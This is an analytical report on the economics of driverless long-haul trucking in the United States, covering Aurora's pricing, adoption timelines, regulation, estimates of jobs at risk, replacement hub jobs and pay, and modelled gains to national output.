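Running a truck cost carriers $2.336 a mile in 2025, according to ATRI's annual survey. In the previous year's survey, drivers' wages and benefits were about $1.00 a mile, or 44% of the total.

A carrier can't save that whole dollar, because it has to pay for the driving system. Aurora plans to sell its service in two ways. Either Aurora owns and insures the truck and hauls the load for more than $2 a mile, or the carrier buys the truck and subscribes to the driving system for more than 85 cents a mile. Aurora wants to start moving customers to the subscription in 2027.

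At 85 cents, the subscription saves 15 cents a mile on labour, or 6% of the cost of running the truck. Even that saving can disappear on a short route. Suppose a driverless truck runs between two transfer hubs and a local driver spends an hour at each end collecting and delivering the trailer. At an assumed $35 an hour for pay and benefits, the sums look like this:

| | Dallas to Houston, 240 miles | Fort Worth to Phoenix, 1,000 miles |
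|---|---|---|
| Cost of a long-haul driver | $240 | $1,000 |
| Driving system | $204 | $850 |
| Local drivers | $70 | $70 |
| Labour saving | –$34 | $80 |

The industry's favourite first route therefore makes a good test but a poor business, unless the truck can go straight to the customer.

The stronger case for driverless trucks is that they can work longer hours. On an earnings call, Aurora (2025) said its busiest truck had covered nearly 18,000 miles in a month, about twice the industry's average rate. That is nearly 600 miles a day, roughly what a lone driver would cover by working a full shift every day of the month. Aurora seems to be planning for its whole fleet to do about as well. It expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, which at $2 a mile means 200,000 miles per truck.

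Carriers pay roughly 40 cents a mile for trucks and trailers. Doubling annual mileage could save up to 20 cents a mile by spreading the cost of the equipment over more miles. The real saving would be smaller, because trucks wear out with use. At 200,000 miles a year, Aurora's new trucks would reach their million-mile design life in five years.

Together, the labour and equipment savings come to at most 35 cents a mile, or 15%. That matches the bottom of the 15% to 25% range in the study for Aurora. Reaching 25% would require a cheaper driving system or large savings elsewhere, such as on fuel. Insurance costs carriers about 10 cents a mile, so even the 40% reduction forecast in that study would save only 4 cents.

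Driverless trucks would still need some paid human labour. If a tyre bursts, Aurora sends an employee, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). The subscription may cover some of the roadside help, fuelling, inspection and remote assistance, but a carrier would have to pay for the rest.

It is also unclear whether Aurora can make money at these prices. It lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026, and its operations used $225 million in cash. It had nearly $1.2 billion left, enough for a little over five quarters at that rate. The second-generation hardware costs about half as much to build, but the company will probably still need new investors or much higher revenue by late 2027.

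### What holds the trucks back

Highways lack the pedestrians and frequent junctions that complicate driving in cities, but a loaded truck at highway speed takes much longer to stop than a car. Its sensors must therefore detect a stalled vehicle or a tyre in the road from much further away. Paxton argues that the danger of a catastrophic failure is a large part of why driverless trucks have taken longer than robotaxis.

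Developers also approve their systems for one set of conditions at a time. Aurora launched in daylight and began driverless night runs in July 2025. It expected to finish validating its system for rain and heavy wind with its January 2026 software, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. Until a system can handle rain, its trucks must park or use a human driver on wet days. Snow is another obstacle, though the southern routes largely avoid it. Four of the five states that depend most on truck driving (Nebraska, Iowa, North Dakota and Wyoming) have snowy winters, so driverless trucks may reach their roads late. Drivers employed in those states could still lose southern routes sooner.

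Route approval is slow at first, because even the return trip needs separate validation. Aurora took about 14 months to go from one route to 10. Later routes should go faster if they share highways with earlier ones or if the software works on unfamiliar roads, but each new destination also needs somewhere to fuel, inspect and repair the trucks.

The supply of suitable trucks may be a tighter limit. A driverless truck needs backup steering and braking systems because nobody is in the cab to take over if the main ones fail, and truck makers have to design these into the vehicle. Manufacturers also have a lot of influence, as Paccar's request for an observer showed, so a developer can finish its software and still be unable to remove the person from the cab.

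For now, the small supply of driverless trucks limits their spread much more than the slow replacement of old trucks does. Roush, which builds Aurora's trucks, aims to be producing 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. If long-haul carriers replace each of their 450,000 trucks after about five years, they buy about 90,000 a year. Half a year's purchases would then be enough to make 10% of the fleet driverless.

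Insurance could speed or slow the spread of driverless trucks. The Supreme Court has ruled that freight brokers can be liable for crashes by the carriers they hire, and Fong reports that the largest broker, C.H. Robinson, recently lost a $604 million suit. Brokers may now prefer carriers that can document their safety, which could favour driverless fleets. But a jury might award just as much against a technology company, and insurers have little crash history to base prices on.

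Freight patterns also limit how fast driverless trucks could spread, because much truckload freight doesn't follow busy, regular routes. A carrier may send a truck from Houston to a small town in Missouri once a month, and no developer would spend much on approving that trip. The first 10% of long-haul freight should therefore be considerably easier to automate than the last 50%.

### State and federal law

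Texas and Arizona have long welcomed driverless trucks. California was the largest gap in the southern network until April 2026, when it began allowing tests of heavy autonomous trucks. Fong points out that companies can now plan for trips between Fort Worth and the Inland Empire, the warehouse district around Riverside.

In August, California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Aurora and Kodiak the first permits to test self-driving trucks. Commercial driverless service would come later. A few days before the permits were issued, the Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*; see also Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). A win for the union could delay driverless service along the whole route to the Pacific ports.

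Some lawmakers want to go further and require a person on board. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human operator in every heavy autonomous truck, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. A new governor takes office in January 2027 and may see the issue differently.

Such a law would remove most of the economic case for driverless trucks. A carrier that paid for both a driver and a system costing 85 cents a mile would spend about $3.19 a mile instead of $2.34, or 36% more. It could recover some of that if the person were allowed to sleep while the truck drove, but few carriers would buy driverless trucks on those terms.

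The federal bill on driverless trucks would override state laws and create a national framework. If it passes in that form, states could probably no longer require a human operator in trucks passing through. Otherwise, one large state could still interrupt a coast-to-coast network by requiring one.

Warning beacons are a smaller legal problem, and regulators have solved it only temporarily. Fong reports that one technology company called the old rule on warning triangles the "one thing standing in [autonomous trucks'] way". The five-year federal exemption for beacons expires in 2031, when even fast-growing fleets might still be small. A permanent solution would have to come through the wider update of federal rules described in *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026).

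### Developers, Teamsters and owner-operators

Developers argue that their trucks will be safer, since software doesn't get tired, drunk or distracted. Crashes involving trucks kill more than 5,000 people a year, so even a modest improvement would save many lives. Developers also say that driverless trucks can fill vacancies in a tight labour market like 2026's.

Highway data can't yet confirm the safety claim, though it is plausible. Large trucks travel more than 300 billion miles a year in the United States, and crashes involving them kill roughly one person for every 60 million miles. Aurora's 440,000 miles are less than 1% of those 60 million. A fleet of 200 trucks, each covering 200,000 miles a year, would drive 40 million miles annually, so useful evidence on fatal crashes is some years away. Meanwhile, each company writes its own safety case and judges when it is complete.

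The Teamsters want a trained person in the cab, for safety and to protect jobs. Many of their members have particular reason to worry about their jobs because they work for parcel and less-than-truckload carriers, whose fixed runs between terminals suit driverless trucks well. On safety, a person on board can deal with a fire, a shifting load or a police officer's instructions, and developers have to find another way to handle each of these.

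Fong, who favours unionising drivers, thinks driverless trucks are being deployed too slowly to spoil drivers' chance to organise. He also argues that safe roads depend more on regulation and public investment than on better sensors. This is a fair criticism of how regulators treat the worst human-driven carriers, but it doesn't show that driverless trucks are dangerous, and both strict rules and better sensors could save lives.

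Automation would threaten owner-operators differently, by lowering freight rates on the busiest routes, and they have no employer to bargain with. Their association's public objection to the beacons is about safety. Warning triangles stand well behind the trailer, while the beacons sit on the cab, so a motorist coming over a hill might see the warning later. However, the beacons start flashing at once.

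### How many years is "fast"?

The table shows how long driverless trucks would take to spread if Aurora meets its target of 200 at the end of 2026 and the national driverless fleet then grows at a steady rate. It assumes a long-haul fleet of 450,000 trucks, one for each driver at a long-distance (over 150 miles) truckload carrier. A tenth of that fleet is 45,000 trucks. The next column assumes that each driverless truck covers twice the usual distance, so 112,500 of them could drive half of all long-haul miles.

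| Annual growth | Years to 10% of long-haul trucks | Years to half of long-haul miles | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24.3 (2051) | 28.4 (2055) | Slow |
| 50% | 13.4 (2040) | 15.6 (2042) | Medium |
| 100% | 7.8 (2034) | 9.1 (2036) | Fast |
| 150% | 5.9 (2032) | 6.9 (2033) | Fast |
| 200% | 4.9 (2031) | 5.8 (2032) | Fast |

In this table and the sections that follow, "fast" adoption means driverless trucks drive half of long-haul miles within ten years, by the end of 2036. "Medium" means they reach that share between 2037 and 2046, and "slow" means they reach it after 2046 or never.

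The starting number of trucks matters less than the growth rate. If Aurora finished 2026 with 50 trucks instead of 200, a fleet that doubled every year would reach each milestone two years later. Including less-than-truckload and in-house trucks might raise the estimate of the long-haul fleet by a third, which would delay the milestones by only five months.

The driverless fleet can keep growing only if annual production rises. If Roush built 1,000 trucks every year and each lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 5,000, or about 1% of long-haul trucks.

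Driverless trucking has grown quickly so far. Aurora's trucks had covered 20,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2025 (Aurora 2025) and 100,000 by early October, or about 25,000 a month between those dates. They averaged nearly 40,000 a month over the next nine months. That growth is faster than doubling every year, and Aurora expects its 2027 revenue to be 150% above the level of late 2026. But this pace is harder to sustain with a large fleet. A company can easily double a fleet of five trucks, but to double one of 50,000 within a year, it would have to find factories, service yards and customers for another 50,000.

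Medium adoption looks more likely than fast adoption, mainly because fast adoption would require annual doubling for nine years, even as the easiest routes filled up. Fast adoption is still plausible because software that works on one truck can run on thousands, and a national law could open most highways to driverless trucks at once.

A fast change would also be hard to notice early. With annual doubling, driverless trucks would drive less than 1% of long-haul miles until 2030 and reach 10% in late 2033. Their share would then grow to half in a little over two years.

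## How many driving jobs could driverless trucks replace?

About 600,000 people in the United States drive long-haul heavy trucks. If adoption is fast and driverless trucks cover half of long-haul miles by the end of 2036, they could do the work of roughly 300,000 of those drivers. Local driving at each end of the highway trip might add back about 120,000 jobs, many with lower annual pay.

Published estimates of the number of jobs at risk range from 30,000 to more than 500,000. *Driverless?* (Viscelli, 2018) counted 294,000 long-distance jobs, while *Automation Isn't About to Make Truckers Obsolete* (Gittleman and Monaco, 2019) put the number at about 450,000. Both ends of the range correspond to results from two other researchers, who counted hours of work instead of drivers in 2022.

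The highest estimates are broader in scope. The International Transport Forum's *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017) estimated that up to 4.4 million jobs could be lost in the United States and Europe by 2030. The Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* (2017) warned that more than four million could be lost in the United States alone. The U.S. Department of Commerce found 15.5 million US workers in occupations that automated vehicles could affect to some degree.

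| Estimate | Whose jobs | What the vehicles do | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viscelli | Long-distance drivers at large for-hire carriers | Drive on highways, and later between some terminals | 294,000 |
| Gittleman and Monaco | Drivers on hauls of 201 miles or more | Drive on highways | About 450,000 |
| Driver-hours, 2022 | Drivers on hauls of more than 150 miles | Drive on highways, in the South only or everywhere | 30,000 to over 500,000 |
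| International Transport Forum | All heavy truck drivers in the US and Europe | Drive on highways and in cities | 3.4 to 4.4 million |
| Center for Global Policy Solutions | US truck, delivery, bus and taxi drivers | Drive everywhere | 4.1 million |
| U.S. Department of Commerce | Everyone whose occupation involves much driving | Affect the job to some degree | 15.5 million |

### Whose jobs are in the count?

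The Center for Global Policy Solutions took its numbers from census surveys for 2010 to 2014. More than 3.1 million people drove trucks or made deliveries, almost 600,000 drove buses, and almost 340,000 drove taxis or other hired cars. The Center assumed that fully automated vehicles would arrive quickly and eliminate all of these occupations, so its figure of 4.1 million lost jobs is a count of all these drivers.

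That would take vehicles that can drive on any street in any weather, and something to carry the parcels and help the passengers. Even so, *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of research, still gives an estimate of over four million US jobs, more than a decade after the census surveys.

The Department of Commerce counted 3.8 million people who drove for a living in 2015. Its total rose to 15.5 million when it included people who drove as part of other jobs, such as travelling repair workers. A self-driving van might save repair workers some time, but it wouldn't do the repairs.

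Counting jobs more broadly can also make the share at risk look small. Torc, which develops driverless trucks, calculates in *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025) that about 400,000 long-haul drivers make up 5% of 7.6 million "industry-related jobs". The same 400,000 people make up about 18% of heavy truck drivers.

### Counting the long-haul drivers

No official dataset shows how many drivers do the kind of work driverless trucks could take over. Viscelli, a sociologist, estimated the number from trade publications' lists of the largest carriers. He divided the carriers' revenue from each kind of freight by the revenue one driver typically brings in.

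The 86 largest carriers of general freight in ordinary box trailers earned $30.5 billion from that freight. At $174,000 in revenue per driver, that implies about 175,000 drivers. The same method gave 36,000 drivers for refrigerated truckload freight. These 211,000 truckload jobs had moderate pay and very high turnover.

The less-than-truckload (LTL) carriers on the lists had about 127,000 drivers. Viscelli assumed that 40% of them, or 51,000, ran between terminals and the rest worked locally, though his contacts' figures for individual carriers ranged from 20% to 45%. For parcels, he counted the roughly 32,000 tractors that UPS and FedEx didn't use for LTL and treated each as one job. These LTL and parcel jobs total 83,000 and include some of the best-paid jobs in trucking.

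Viscelli's total of 294,000 jobs leaves out small truckload carriers because he thought they would struggle to buy driverless trucks and learn to run them. Their drivers could still lose work to carriers that do adopt the trucks, and he expected some smaller firms to close or sell up. The total is therefore closer to the number of jobs at the likely buyers than to the number exposed to competition from driverless trucks.

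Gittleman and Monaco, both economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, included carriers of every size. They calculated that about a quarter of heavy trucks make hauls of 201 miles or more, and applied that share to the number of drivers. FreightWaves' *Today's Pickup* gives their result as 456,000 drivers. The precision is misleading, because the federal truck survey behind the share dates from 2002. Monaco told Fleet Owner that there were 300,000 to 400,000 long-haul drivers and that she couldn't say exactly how many of them automation would affect.

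A current total has to combine several sources. The National Academies' figures imply about 450,000 drivers at long-distance truckload carriers of all sizes. Viscelli's LTL and parcel drivers add 83,000. In the 2002 survey, about 8% of in-house driving was long-haul, and the same share of today's million or so in-house drivers would add another 85,000. The total is a little over 600,000, or roughly 27% of heavy truck drivers. The true number could easily be 100,000 higher or lower, because the parts come from different years and use different distance limits.

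### Tasks, roads and weather

In *Truck-Driving Jobs* (2020), Gittleman and Monaco argue that media reports of millions of lost jobs are overstated, partly because drivers do much more than drive. A sensor can detect a soft tyre or an unbalanced load, but someone still has to fix it.

This argument applies to some drivers much more than others. Fuel tankers cover few miles in a day and need careful loading and unloading, so Viscelli thinks they will probably never be driverless (*Will Robotic Trucks Be "Sweatshops on Wheels"?*, 2020). Long-haul truckload drivers have fewer tasks besides driving, and most of these, such as inspecting the truck and signing for the load, come at the start or end of the trip, where a local driver or a dock worker could do them.

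The researchers who counted hours tried to measure how much of the work happens on the highway. They began with a 2017 federal survey of shipments and kept the nearly 1.5 million that went more than 150 miles by truck. Using Google Maps, they split each route into highway driving, at 50 miles an hour or more, and slower driving near towns. They then added the required ten-hour rests.

If driverless trucks could handle every highway in all weather, 94% of these hours would be open to automation. If they ran only in and between the southern states, where companies were testing them, the share would be 10%. Adding the rest of the country from April to September would raise the share to more than half. Adding trips of more than 500 miles in the colder months would add another 33 percentage points.

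The number of jobs at risk therefore depends heavily on whether driverless trucks can handle winter weather. There are about 600,000 long-haul drivers, and a southern network would put the equivalent of 60,000 of their jobs at risk. A system that could also handle snow in Nebraska and Pennsylvania would put several times as many at risk, even if the trucks were no cheaper.

The 94% figure overstates highway driving's share of working time because it includes drivers' rest but leaves out loading and waiting. For example, a truck on a 1,000-mile trip might cover 950 miles of highway at 60 miles an hour and 50 miles of slower roads at 30. Highway driving would then take up 90% of the driving time, or 94% of the trip if the overnight rest is counted as highway time. If the driver also spends five hours on loading, waiting and paperwork, highway driving falls to 70% of working time.

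### Forecasts that have come due

The International Transport Forum's forecast for 2030 can no longer come true. The Forum multiplied the miles it expected trucks to travel by the number of drivers needed per mile, then reduced the result by the share of freight that driverless trucks would carry. It expected the United States and Europe to need 6.4 million drivers in 2030. In its two fast scenarios, 3.4 to 4.4 million of those jobs would be redundant, and 0.9 to 1.3 million would remain in the United States.

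In one of those scenarios, driverless trucks ran on half of long-distance routes from 2021 and in cities from 2022, but regular driverless freight on US highways began in 2025, on a single route. In the other, every long-distance route opened to them in 2028, and cities in 2030. Even if the US driverless fleet doubles every year from 200 trucks at the end of 2026, it will drive less than 1% of long-haul miles until 2030.

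The Forum did not present these scenarios as predictions. It also modelled a slow start in 2030 and a case with no driverless trucks on public roads. The years since 2017 have looked more like those two scenarios, but newspapers and later papers tend to repeat the largest number.

Other forecasts from the same period were also too early. The Forum cites a 2014 survey of 220 conference attendees, whose median guess was that Level 4 vehicles would be using US freeways by 2020. The Center for Global Policy Solutions quotes companies' most optimistic forecasts, which were for fully autonomous vehicles to be in regular use by about 2022.

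Viscelli's timetable has held up better. He called it the most aggressive that was realistic:

| Stage in Viscelli's 2018 timetable | His dates | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots with nobody driving | By 2021 | Began on highways in 2025, at first usually with an observer on board |
| A few carriers running between hubs in the South-west | 2021–25 | Under way on a small scale |
| Several thousand driverless trucks | 2025–28 | 3,200 by the end of 2030 if a fleet of 200 doubles every year |
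| Most long-haul truckload freight in box and refrigerated trailers | 2033–43 | Still possible |

Gittleman and Monaco wrote in 2019 that the country would not lose millions of heavy truck driving jobs "anytime soon". So far they have been right, and the number of employed drivers has risen. But we can infer little from this about how many jobs driverless trucks could eventually replace. Long-haul drivers do much the same work as in 2018, and the trucks that could replace them now exist.

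### How a transfer hub works

Developers often promise that drivers will move from long-haul to local work. The promise depends mostly on transfer hubs, which Viscelli calls "autonomous truck ports". For a typical 500-mile load, the trip would go like this:

1. A local driver collects the loaded trailer from a factory and takes it about 25 miles to a hub beside the interstate.
2. The driver uncouples the trailer and, if the timing works, leaves with another one for delivery nearby.
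3. Hub staff inspect and fuel a driverless tractor and couple it to the waiting trailer.
4. The driverless truck covers the 450 miles of highway without stopping for a rest.
5. At a second hub, staff uncouple the trailer, and another local driver takes it to the customer.

The hub keeps the driverless truck off city streets, where most of Viscelli's contacts in 2018 thought driverless trucking was decades away. It also lets a carrier use a different tractor for each part of the trip, perhaps an electric one in town and a more aerodynamic one without a cab on the highway.

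Some trips won't need a hub. Many large warehouses are within a few miles of an interstate, on wide industrial roads with few pedestrians. A driverless truck that could handle those few miles would go from door to door, leaving no local driving for people to do. Viscelli expected this arrangement to eliminate more jobs than any other he considered. Carriers have good reason to prefer it wherever it works, because it avoids the expense of building hubs and swapping trailers. Some of the local jobs at hubs could therefore be temporary.

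Another possibility, the human-led platoon, would keep more people on the highway. One driver leads a line of driverless trucks and deals with breakdowns and other surprises. With two trucks following each leader, 99 trucks would need 33 drivers. Viscelli thought that this would leave fewer but much better long-haul jobs, and that it posed fewer technical problems than trucks driving alone. *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (2026) adds that drivers could move into local work, supervise several vehicles or oversee a fleet remotely. All of these jobs are plausible, but whether they could replace the old ones depends on how many there are.

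### What happens to 100 long-haul jobs?

Suppose a long-haul driver covers 110,000 miles a year, including 10,000 with an empty trailer. The other 100,000 miles are enough for 200 loads of 500 miles each, so 100 drivers haul 20,000 loads a year.

With transfer hubs, each load needs a local driver at both ends. If driving, coupling and waiting take two hours at each end, the 20,000 loads need 80,000 hours of local work a year. A local driver working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year, so the hubs create 40 local driving jobs.

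The table changes the assumptions one at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumption | Loads a year | Local driving jobs per 100 long-haul jobs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 500-mile loads, two hours at each end | 20,000 | 40 |
| One hour at each end | 20,000 | 20 |
| Three hours at each end | 20,000 | 60 |
| 1,000-mile loads | 10,000 | 20 |
| 250-mile loads | 40,000 | 80 |
| Local drivers work 59 hours a week | 20,000 | 27 |
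| Trucks go straight to the customer | 20,000 | 0 |
| 20% more loads | 24,000 | 48 |
| 50% more loads | 30,000 | 60 |
| Three hours at each end and 50% more loads | 30,000 | 90 |

None of these cases replaces all 100 jobs. Viscelli's own projection is close to the starting case. He expected hubs to create at least 100,000 local driving jobs, or 34 for every 100 of the 294,000 at risk.

Hubs would also create jobs that involve no driving. If staff spend half an hour on each trailer at each hub, the 20,000 loads need ten hub workers. About 50 driverless trucks could cover the highway miles, and they would need roughly ten remote assistants if each could look after 20 trucks at a time. This brings the total in the starting case to 60 jobs of all kinds.

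Developers who want to promise a local job for every long-haul job face another problem, because the more local work a load needs, the less a carrier gains by automating the drive. At the prices assumed earlier, Aurora's driving system and four hours of local work would cost $23 more than a human driver for a 500-mile load, so the carrier could gain from automation only by running the truck for more hours a day.

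Local jobs come closest to replacing long-haul jobs on 250-mile trips, but automating those trips would lose the carrier even more money. The carrier has a better reason to automate 1,000-mile trips, where only 20 local jobs replace every 100 long-haul jobs.

### Could cheaper freight make up the difference?

The International Transport Forum left out the extra freight that lower prices would bring, and acknowledged that it had therefore probably overstated the fall in demand for drivers.

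In the starting case, the number of loads would need to rise by 150% to replace all the lost jobs. Driverless trucks might cut costs by 15% to 25%. If carriers passed on the whole saving, and each 1% fall in price brought 1% more loads, the number of loads would grow by 15% to 25%, and the 40 local jobs would become 46 to 50. Even a 50% increase in loads would raise the number of local jobs to only 60.

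Bank tellers are the usual counterexample to the claim that automation cuts jobs. The Forum describes research on US banks, which installed 400,000 cash machines while their total number of staff held steady. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and each new branch still needed several tellers. By contrast, an extra driverless load needs only about four hours of a local driver's time, compared with more than a day's work for a long-haul driver.

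Freight may also grow for reasons unrelated to automation. Torc cites a forecast that trucks will carry 13.99 billion tons in 2035, up 24% from 2024, and argues that automation will "augment and improve, not replace" the workforce. The next table applies that growth to the fast-adoption case, in which driverless trucks cover half of long-haul miles and 40 local jobs are gained for each 100 long-haul jobs removed.

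| | No growth in freight | 24% more freight |
|---|---|---|
| Long-haul drivers needed without driverless trucks | 600,000 | 744,000 |
| Long-haul drivers needed with them | 300,000 | 372,000 |
| Local jobs added at hubs | 120,000 | 149,000 |
| Change in driving jobs from today | –180,000 | –79,000 |
| Change caused by driverless trucks | –180,000 | –223,000 |

If the market grows, employment falls much less from today's level, and this comparison favours Torc's argument. But the growth would have created 144,000 long-haul jobs without driverless trucks, so automation replaces more jobs in the growing market than in the flat one. The job loss doesn't equal the number of layoffs in either case, because some drivers would retire or leave anyway.

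Torc also points out that more than 240,000 truck driving jobs become available each year. Most openings in an occupation this size come from people leaving, so there can be many even while the occupation shrinks.

Viscelli was more optimistic about the total number of jobs, mainly because of online shopping. He thought new delivery and local trucking jobs might outnumber the long-haul jobs lost. Delivery work has grown since 2018, but people were still driving nearly all long-haul trucks during that growth. A displaced driver could take one of those delivery jobs, though the job would probably have existed without automation.

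### Are the new jobs as good?

Viscelli feared that local driving at the hubs would resemble port trucking, in which drivers haul containers between ships and nearby warehouses. The pay figures he collected, from about 2014 to 2017, are too old to show what drivers earn now, but they give an idea of how pay differs between jobs.

| Job | Average annual pay, about 2014–17 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
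| Long-haul truckload driver | $46,641 to $53,690 | Weeks away from home, very high turnover |
| LTL driver between terminals | $69,208 | Regular runs, often unionised |
| Parcel driver between terminals | $59,660 | Regular runs, often unionised |
| Port driver, employee | $35,000 | Long days with a lot of waiting |
| Port driver, contractor | $28,783 | The same, with few benefits |
| Delivery driver | $35,610 | Local work with a lot of carrying |

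If 100 truckload drivers on $46,641 gave way to 40 local drivers on $35,000, total pay would fall by 70%.

The change may not be so bad for a truckload driver who gets one of the 40 jobs. Viscelli writes that many long-haul drivers work 80 hours a week or more. At 80 hours a week for 50 weeks, pay of $46,641 a year came to less than $12 an hour. Port drivers in the surveys he used averaged 59 hours a week, so an employee earning $35,000 a year also made a little under $12 an hour. The truckload driver would earn a quarter less a year but work about a quarter fewer hours, and could usually sleep at home.

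Many people dislike long-haul truckload work. Viscelli describes a study of more than 5,000 newly hired drivers at one large carrier, where half had left within about 27 weeks. But the drivers who stay may feel differently. The researchers who counted hours also interviewed five truck drivers, and nearly all of them found shorter trips at lower pay unattractive. Five drivers are too few to represent the occupation, but their objection follows from the way carriers pay. Truckload carriers generally pay by the mile, so a driver on short trips spends more of the day waiting without pay.

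LTL and parcel drivers would have more to lose, because they already have regular runs and good pay. Their best alternative might be local work for the same employer. LTL drivers who collected and delivered freight earned around $60,000 a year, about $9,600 less than those who drove between terminals. So local truck driving can pay fairly well, but much depends on the employer and whether there is a union.

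Port trucking pays badly partly because it is easy to enter. A short trip doesn't require a very reliable truck, and firms can pass the cost of old equipment and long waits on to contractors. More than 80% of the port drivers surveyed were contractors, and Viscelli believes the great majority of them should legally have been employees. Apps that offer each local trip to many drivers at once could push pay down further at the hubs. But a carrier with an expensive driverless truck waiting for a trailer would lose money whenever a local driver was late, so it might pay more for reliable drivers.

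The location of the replacement jobs could be harder to fix than their pay. A long-haul driver who is away for weeks can live almost anywhere, and Viscelli notes that many experienced truckload drivers live in rural areas with few other well-paid jobs. Hubs would be beside interstates on the edges of large cities, and their drivers would have to get there every day. If a driver lives in rural Arkansas and hauls freight between Dallas and Atlanta, the replacement jobs would be in those two cities.

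## What would the national economy gain from driverless trucks?

Driverless trucks would raise US output by about 0.2% if they carried a third of trucking's freight at 20% lower cost. In a $31 trillion economy, that is around $64 billion a year. Studies for the US Department of Transportation and others, all using the same economic model, estimate the gain at 0.3% to 0.4% after 30 years, partly because they include the effect of extra investment.

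These are increases in the level of GDP. If a gain of 0.2% took ten years to build up, annual growth would be 0.02 percentage points higher during those years.

### From cheaper freight to higher output

A 1,000-mile trip costs a carrier about $2,340. If automation cut that by 20%, the carrier would save $470. Competition between carriers would push freight rates down, and the factory that hired the truck could then lower its prices. On a trailer of paper towels worth $25,000 (an assumed value), $470 is nearly 2% of the price. On a trailer of electronics worth $1 million, it is less than 0.05%. The largest percentage savings would therefore be on cheap, bulky goods shipped long distances.

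Lower rates would also let efficient producers sell farther away. A paper mill in Georgia might make towels more cheaply than one in Ohio but lose that advantage to the cost of shipping them north. With cheaper freight, it could win Ohio customers. *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking* (Waschik, Taylor et al., 2021) cites an estimate that driverless trucks would raise US domestic and international trade by 3.1%, measured in ton-miles.

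Most of the gain would come from moving the same freight with fewer people and trucks. If a displaced driver finds an equally productive job, the country gets the same freight plus whatever the driver produces in the new job. If the driver stays unemployed, the country gets only the same freight, and the saved wage is just a transfer from the driver to the carrier or its customers.

### A quick estimate

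Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, gives a first approximation of the gain. When an industry becomes more efficient, GDP rises by roughly the percentage cost saving times the industry's sales as a share of GDP. The rule uses sales rather than value added because the saving applies to everything a carrier spends, including fuel.

The 0.2% estimate rests on three assumptions:

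- **Sales:** trucking revenue equals 3.1% of GDP, as it did in 2024.
- **Adoption:** driverless trucks carry one third of that freight.
- **Saving:** they cut the cost of carrying it by 20%, the middle of the 15% to 25% range in the study for Aurora.

Multiplying 3.1% by one third and then by 20% gives 0.21%. The result changes in proportion to each assumption.

| Share of trucking automated | Cost saving | GDP gain | Value in a $31 trillion economy |
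|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 15% | 0.16% | $48 billion |
| One third | 20% | 0.21% | $64 billion |
| One third | 25% | 0.26% | $80 billion |
| One quarter | 15% | 0.12% | $36 billion |

The last row is closest to what fast adoption might bring by the end of 2036. About half of for-hire drivers do long-haul work, so automating half of long-haul miles would cover roughly a quarter of for-hire trucking. A 15% saving is about the most a carrier could expect at Aurora's planned prices.

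The rule leaves out the small benefit of extra freight. Suppose a 20% price cut brings 20% more loads. The gain on each extra load ranges from nearly the full 20%, for shippers who would have sent it after a tiny cut, to almost nothing, for those who needed the whole cut. The average gain is half the saving, and including it raises the estimate from 0.21% to 0.23%.

A more serious limitation is that Hulten's theorem assumes competitive markets in which displaced workers and equipment find other uses.

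### The government's model

Waschik and colleagues made a more detailed estimate for the Department of Transportation. They used USAGE-Hwy, a general equilibrium model, which simulates the whole economy and lets prices, wages and employment in all industries adjust to one another. An industry that expands in the model must draw workers and capital from somewhere else. The researchers ran the model with and without driverless trucks and compared the results over 30 years.

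The researchers assumed that a driverless truck needs no driver, uses 5.2% less fuel and cuts equipment costs by 45% because it can run almost nonstop. They also assumed that the technology adds $100,000 to the price of a truck at first and $50,000 later, and that carriers replace long-haul trucks every nine years. They capped the driverless share of the long-haul fleet at 81.4% because some loads, such as hazardous materials, would still need a person on board.

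The study compares slow, medium and fast adoption, in which driverless trucks make up 19%, 48% and 75% of new purchases after ten years. On the fast path, about 41% of the long-haul fleet is driverless by then. That is close to fast adoption as defined earlier, because driverless trucks can cover more miles than others.

On the fast path, GDP is 0.34% higher after 30 years, and the average worker earns $267 more a year. On the slow path, GDP is at least 0.3% higher, and the average worker earns $203 more. (The fast-path GDP gain also appears in the study as 0.38%, apparently through confusion with the growth in the capital stock.) For-hire trucking grows by about 4% but employs 20% to 25% fewer people.

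The study's measure of household welfare is probably a better guide to living standards than its wage figure. It covers what households consume, adjusted for medical costs and road deaths, so it accounts for money spent on new trucks. Welfare rises by an average of $69 a year per person on the fast path, or about $145 per worker, and by $35 per person on the slow path.

Two later studies used newer data in the same model: *Evaluating the impact of autonomous long-haul trucking deployment in California using USAGE-Hwy* (Waschik, 2021) and *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy* (Taylor and Waschik, 2022).

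| National results | Adoption | GDP gain after 30 years | Extra jobs, yearly average | Most layoffs of long-haul drivers in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waschik and colleagues | Slow | At least 0.3% | 26,400 | None |
| Waschik and colleagues | Fast | 0.34% | 35,100 | 11,300 |
| Waschik | Fast | 0.32% | 23,700 | 11,600 |
| Taylor and Waschik | Slow | 0.35% | 35,800 | None |
| Taylor and Waschik | Fast | 0.40% | 48,300 | Almost 10,000 |

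None of the three studies found layoffs on the medium path either.

All three studies share a model and most of their assumptions, so their similar results do not independently confirm one another. They differ on how much freight would grow. Taylor and Waschik found that for-hire trucking would expand by about 8%, twice as much as in the first study, while rail output would fall by 10.5% as shippers switched to trucks.

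Taylor and Waschik also checked their result by hand, using a version of Hulten's rule. They multiplied trucking's labour and capital costs, as a share of GDP, by the percentage that automation saves.

| | Share of GDP | Saving | Contribution to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-hire labour | 0.57% | 24.2% | 0.14% |
| For-hire capital | 0.29% | 18.6% | 0.05% |
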